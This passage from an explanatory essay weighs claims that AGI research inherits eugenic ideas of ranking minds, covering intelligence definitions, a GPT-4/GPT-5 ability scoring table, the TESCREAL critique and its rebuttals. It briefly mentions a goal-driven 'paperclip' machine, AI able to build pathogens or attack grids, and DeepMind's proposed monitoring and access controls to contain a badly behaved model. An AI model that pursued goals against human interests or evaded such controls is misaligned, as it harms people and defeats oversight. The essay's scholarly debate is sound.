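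Every step is open to dispute. *AI vs IQ*, Cave's review of a collection of essays on runaway machine intelligence, reports that most contributors follow David Hume in separating intelligence from values, while a minority follow Immanuel Kant and expect great intellect to bring goodness with it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the instrumentality thesis as a choice, and note that we could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. Under that definition, the paperclip machine would count as less intelligent but be just as dangerous.

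An old story about masters and slaves may well explain why robots in films want to rule us, and perhaps why the subject gets so much attention, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

### Whether the origin matters

All five suggestions invite the charge of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. Galton developed the idea of statistical correlation while studying heredity, and epidemiologists now use it to find out what makes people ill. His views on race don't make their results less reliable. Cave accepts the general point in his review. He used to be sceptical of superintelligent machines because the people predicting them sounded religious, but he came to think that ancient fantasies about a technology don't show it won't arrive. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they built aircraft.

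Cave's best answer to the charge is that he claims old associations still affect what people believe, and the history of a belief is relevant to that claim. The charge would defeat his argument if he had said that intelligence is unreal because eugenicists promoted it. For comparison, if a drug company paid for a trial of its own product, that is a reason to read the trial closely, but not yet a reason to think the drug useless. This answer limits his argument, because history can help us decide where to look for bias, but somebody still has to find it in what people do now.

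### How AI researchers define and score intelligence

Definitions of intelligence may be one way old hierarchies enter AI. In December 1994, soon after *The Bell Curve* appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* printed a statement on intelligence by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, with 52 signatories. It defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly. It also described gaps between the average IQ scores of Black and white Americans and said there was no definitive explanation for them. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason notes (Bjarnason, in *Linda Gottfredson*) that Microsoft's 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* was based on her definition. *Sparks* claimed to find early signs of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4.

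Her definition had reached AI earlier. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quoted it and called their own compatible but more general. They left out the list of abilities and scored an agent on how well it achieves goals across every environment a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment as simple as a guessing game counts for far more than one as complex as a hospital ward. K also depends on the programming language. The formula doesn't mention race or class, but someone still had to choose the weights. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*,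 give this proposal as an example of "Presuming Value-Neutrality", which means treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical judgements.

The values in other definitions are easier to see. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a standard that leaves out bringing up your own children. Some researchers require an AGI to be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, while others exclude physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to make such choices openly and to let more people take part in them, but do not regard the choices themselves as errors.

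This supports Cave's claim that the concept is thick. It gives less support to his claim that the concept brings old hierarchies with it, because the values in a definition can come from other sources. A company that defines AGI by paid work, for example, may be thinking about its customers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the literature on human testing, which makes it less likely that the typical definition inherited those hierarchies directly.

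*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived by factor analysis. Carroll is the psychologist who answered Gould. Assessors award up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities, based on specific tasks, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

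| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The lineage is easy to trace here. Raymond Cattell and Carroll both signed Gottfredson's statement. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, an analogy they credit to Arthur Jensen, a psychologist best known for arguing that racial gaps in IQ are partly genetic. This history doesn't settle whether memory storage should get ten points.

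GPT-5 would score 90 per cent if only the first four abilities counted, and 35 per cent if only the other six did. Hendrycks's team compare an artificial mind to an engine, limited by its weakest part, but they add the scores, so strong parts make up for weak ones. If they multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would bring its total to zero. The team acknowledge much of this. They call equal weighting one of many reasonable schemes, warn that the total could be misleading, and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also say that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

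The choice of abilities also has odd results. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing. Nobody proposes to grade deaf people with the scheme, which is meant for machines, but it counts hearing as part of general intelligence. In *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), which the Social Science Research Council discusses, Williams argues that AI projects repeat the eugenic habit of separating worthy minds from unworthy ones. A scoring scheme for software is weak evidence of that, but it shows how easily a standard for minds can leave people out.

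Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments and no correct way to sort or weigh them, so for any formula that gives a system one score, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different one. Human strengths are not a neutral standard, since we are good at seeing and talking but poor at holding long lists in our heads. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman skill in some areas and mistakes in others that hardly any person would make. An AI's high score on an IQ test is therefore little evidence of what else it can do, even if such a score may go with wider abilities in people.

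They are right about totals, but some rankings don't need a total. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it scores at least as high under any set of weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, also requires no common scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a lopsided system is much more likely to appear than one that beats us at almost everything. A lopsided system could still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to create a pandemic pathogen, or to run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, might arrive before AGI.

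## Gebru and Torres's case that the pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and Torres ask why so many AI researchers want to build AGI. They argue that the values behind much of this effort come from twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They draw on the writings of leading figures, reporting about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

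"TESCREAL" began as an abbreviation. In a conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres explains that they could hardly mention Nick Bostrom without listing half a dozen movements he had belonged to or influenced. The acronym joins the initials of seven:

| Movement | Central idea | Early landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed present human mental and bodily limits | Julian Huxley's essay, 1957 |
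| Extropianism | Intelligence, lifespan and freedom should expand without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass us and transform the world | The word, 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern form) | We should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
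| Effective altruism | We should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | The word, 2017 |

Torres, who was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement, calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle.

### From breeding people to building minds

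The DAIR paper divides eugenics into two waves. The first was the selective breeding that Galton and his followers promoted, which works over many generations. The second followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which promised to change traits within a single generation. Clinics could then rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence, whereas officials had earlier ranked the couples themselves.

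Gebru and Torres use transhumanism to connect this history to AI. Some first-wave eugenicists wanted to go beyond perfecting human beings and imagined successors who would surpass us. Modern transhumanists kept that ambition and adopted new technologies to pursue it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that the "posthumans" they hope for would have extremely high IQs, among other powers. If the aim is a mind that ranks above ours, building a machine might achieve it sooner than changing human biology.

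Goertzel is the clearest example of someone with both transhumanist and AGI ambitions. In 2007 he co-edited the first book on AGI, a name suggested by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel said he wanted "transhuman AGI". According to Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, contributors to the book noted that general intelligence had become a nearly taboo subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*.

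The funding is easier to trace. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also started LessWrong. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at his house after a 2010 conference on the singularity. He invested in the company, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on existential risk. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's best-known donor.

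People sympathetic to these movements therefore helped fund the start of three leading AI companies, though their share of the funding soon shrank. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but maintains that profit is only part of the explanation.

Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of first-wave eugenics survive. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to an Extropian mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email when it resurfaced in 2023, but said he would leave to others the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres regards that as a failure to withdraw the claim. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring members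 that deducted points for an IQ below 120. Torres also found several leading longtermists citing Charles Murray with approval.

These examples are damning for the people involved. But a critic went looking for them, so they don't show how common such views are, though the DAIR paper calls them pervasive. They also don't show that prejudice shaped the products. Gebru and Torres note that OpenAI's contractor paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. That is a serious charge, but companies with no interest in IQ have also sent unpleasant work where labour is cheap.

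### Julian Huxley's transhumanism

In February 1951 the biologist Julian Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it transhumanism. He used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a book of essays in 1957. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, shows that Huxley had already spent decades arguing that humanity's destiny was to take charge of its own evolution. Huxley was also a convinced eugenicist and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

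Other eugenicists of his generation wrote in much the same way. In 1935 the geneticist Hermann Muller predicted that our descendants would surpass us by more than we surpass amoebae. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a favourite of later transhumanists, has likened the gap between the affairs of future "superminds" and ours to the gap between ours and those of bacteria. Both men ranked all creatures on a single scale of mental power and expected future beings to rank far above humans.

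That is good evidence that the ideas are related, but weaker evidence that one group got them from the other. Dunér finds that today's transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at any length, and she calls the history contested. Her working hypothesis is that Huxley developed a vision that many people later came to share, so they could have reached parts of it independently. Her study mostly leaves out AI, so it supports a link between eugenics and transhumanism but provides little evidence about the link between transhumanism and AGI.

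Huxley's views also complicate the claim that the old prejudices were passed down with the ideas. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon attacked the race science of their day. A eugenicist could want to breed better people without accepting Brigham's ranking of Nordics above everyone else.

### Parents' choices and state control

Torres calls transhumanism a kind of "liberal eugenics", which means leaving decisions about enhancement to individuals and parents instead of the state. Its defenders consider this difference decisive. Bostrom argued in *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003) that the worst abuses of the eugenics movement would not have happened if governments had left the choice to parents. The philosopher Julian Savulescu adds that his own proposals have nothing to do with race. A couple who choose an embryo with a low risk of heart disease do not wrong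 anyone in the way Virginia wronged Carrie Buck when it sterilized her by force.

They are right about Buck. But British eugenicists relied far more on persuasion than American ones did, so a programme didn't have to be coercive to be eugenic. Some defenders of enhancement also go further than letting people choose. Savulescu and Guy Kahane (2009) hold that parents have a moral obligation to select the child with the best chance of the best life. A year earlier, Savulescu and Ingmar Persson wrote that if anyone develops a safe way of making people more moral, everyone should have to use it. Torres expects liberal eugenics to restrict freedom in practice, and it might do so without any law if schools and employers came to expect enhancement.

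A better dividing line may be the aim. A couple who want a clever child are usually thinking of their own family, whereas someone who worries that clever people are having too few children is thinking of the whole population. Torres quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, where Bostrom raises this worry and imagines a future species "less brainy but more fertile" than ours. The quotation is fair, since the fear is almost the same as Terman's. But Torres leaves out that Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it.

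### Choosing embryos for intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers making people cleverer as one of several routes to a superhuman intellect. He sets aside old-fashioned breeding programmes, which would be slow and would face major moral and political obstacles, and turns to selecting embryos in a fertility clinic. Suppose the genetic part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

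expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

Choosing the best of a hundred would gain about 19 points. Both figures assume that the clinic can read every genetic influence on IQ from an embryo's DNA. With a test whose predictions correlate only 0.3 with the true genetic values, choosing the best of ten would gain about 3.5 points.

Selecting embryos this way literally ranks minds by a single number, because the method requires someone to put the embryos in order. The score is a total, so it doesn't show which abilities the parents are choosing. Still, the chapter is about how superintelligence might come about, and the 2003 article is clearer evidence that Bostrom approves of genetic enhancement.

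More recent evidence comes from the *Wall Street Journal* article *Inside Silicon Valley's Growing Obsession With Having Smarter Babies* (2025), which described companies that sell predictions of embryos' IQ, one of them for as much as $50,000. It also profiled Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years on AI safety and now promotes technology for having smarter children, who he hopes will be able to handle advanced AI. A few months later the newspaper reported that Altman and his husband had backed Preventive, a start-up that studies gene editing in embryos. Preventive says it wants to prevent hereditary disease, so the investment does not show that Altman favours selecting for intelligence.

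Some people close to AI therefore do support choosing cleverer children, as critics say. But a few investors and one mathematician are a poor sample of a field that employs many thousands. And while Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a wish to improve the human stock, Benson-Tilsen turned to human enhancement because he was afraid of AGI.

### Whether the seven belong together

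The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym has some use, because outsiders can miss how much people who disagree about AI have in common. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread among the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

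Torres's definitions give the complaint some basis. In the Truthdig article, a "TESCREAList" is anyone linked to more than one of the movements, so someone could qualify by reading LessWrong and giving money for malaria nets. Brennan also doubts that the movements' philosophy is as dangerous as Torres says. Large funders in effective altruism split their money between people alive now and people in the future, and Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over a factual question, how likely AI is to kill us.

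Gebru and Torres anticipate part of this. They write that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. That is reasonable, since a founder's beliefs can set a company's course whatever its engineers think. But the claim then needs evidence of what motivated the founders and funders, and a list of shared memberships provides only some of it. Brennan's essay barely discusses eugenics, so it has no bearing on the history of transhumanism.

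James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh criticize Gebru and Torres more harshly. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse the pair of linking people and institutions the way conspiracy theorists do, and of ignoring each movement's progressive wing. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

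Hughes can point to evidence for that progressive wing. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes, who once ran membership surveys for the World Transhumanist Association, recalls that about 40 per cent of members were on the left, 20 per cent were libertarians and only one or two per cent were on the far right. *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (Hughes, 2021) describes a declaration that a dozen futurists wrote in Paris in 2014, calling for an alliance with campaigners for reproductive and disability rights. More than a hundred people and organisations endorsed it.

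The charge of conspiracy thinking seems unfair. Gebru and Torres rely largely on published grants, investments and writings, and friends can fund one another's projects without any secret plan. The objection that they neglect the movement's left wing is better, though it weakens their claim about prejudice more than their claim about ancestry. Muller was a socialist who tried to interest Stalin in his eugenic proposals, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who shared many of his hopes for improving humanity, was a Marxist, so a movement can lean left and still descend from eugenics. Hughes himself says that billionaires' money has changed transhumanism since his surveys, and Gebru and Torres write mainly about those billionaires.

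### Other sources of the ambition

A larger difficulty is that people wanted to build a general machine intelligence before any of the seven movements had organised. In 1955, McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to work towards machines capable of the most advanced human thought. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line*, explains the later term "AGI" as a protest by researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Programs such as Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else, and these researchers used the term to return to the original goal. Mitchell's explanation does not depend on eugenics. Gebru thinks AI had eugenic undertones from McCarthy's time onwards, but in the Truthdig conversation she mentions this only in passing and says the direct link she found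 was Goertzel.

She also says there that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible, did not come from the bundle. She says DeepMind and OpenAI brought the two groups together. Torres remembers longtermists struggling to get Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. The bundle's members thus supplied early money, a name for the goal and much of the talk of paradise and extinction, while researchers with other interests supplied the methods. No one knows whether companies would be pursuing AGI without the bundle's members. A machine that could do most paid work would have found investors, though perhaps later and with less talk of saving humanity.

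### Testing a system with no fixed purpose

In the DAIR paper, Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the link to eugenics. An engineer who tests a bridge knows what the bridge is for, and therefore what loads to put on it. A system meant to do any task in any setting has no such defined use, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design proper tests of what it should and should not do. They want researchers to build systems with defined purposes instead. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems and more. Within three days, users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta had withdrawn the public demonstration. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues likewise urge researchers to prefer specific goals to AGI, arguing that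 vague goals lead to poor science.

A defined purpose does not guarantee a good test, however. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its purpose was clear, but the checks did not show how it would perform in the conditions in which doctors would use it. A hospital that uses a general model only to draft discharge letters, on the other hand, can test it on that task. The argument is strongest against a chatbot that millions of people can ask for anything.

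Developers have responded by testing for particular dangers and adding safeguards in case the tests miss something. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines "safety cases", reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and proposes monitoring and access controls to limit the harm a badly behaved model could do. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* reports that assessments of what models can do now inform decisions about releasing them. As of late 2026, then, companies do test general models, and the tests can reveal dangers that someone thought to look for, but Gebru and Torres are right that a good result is little evidence of safety in uses nobody tried.
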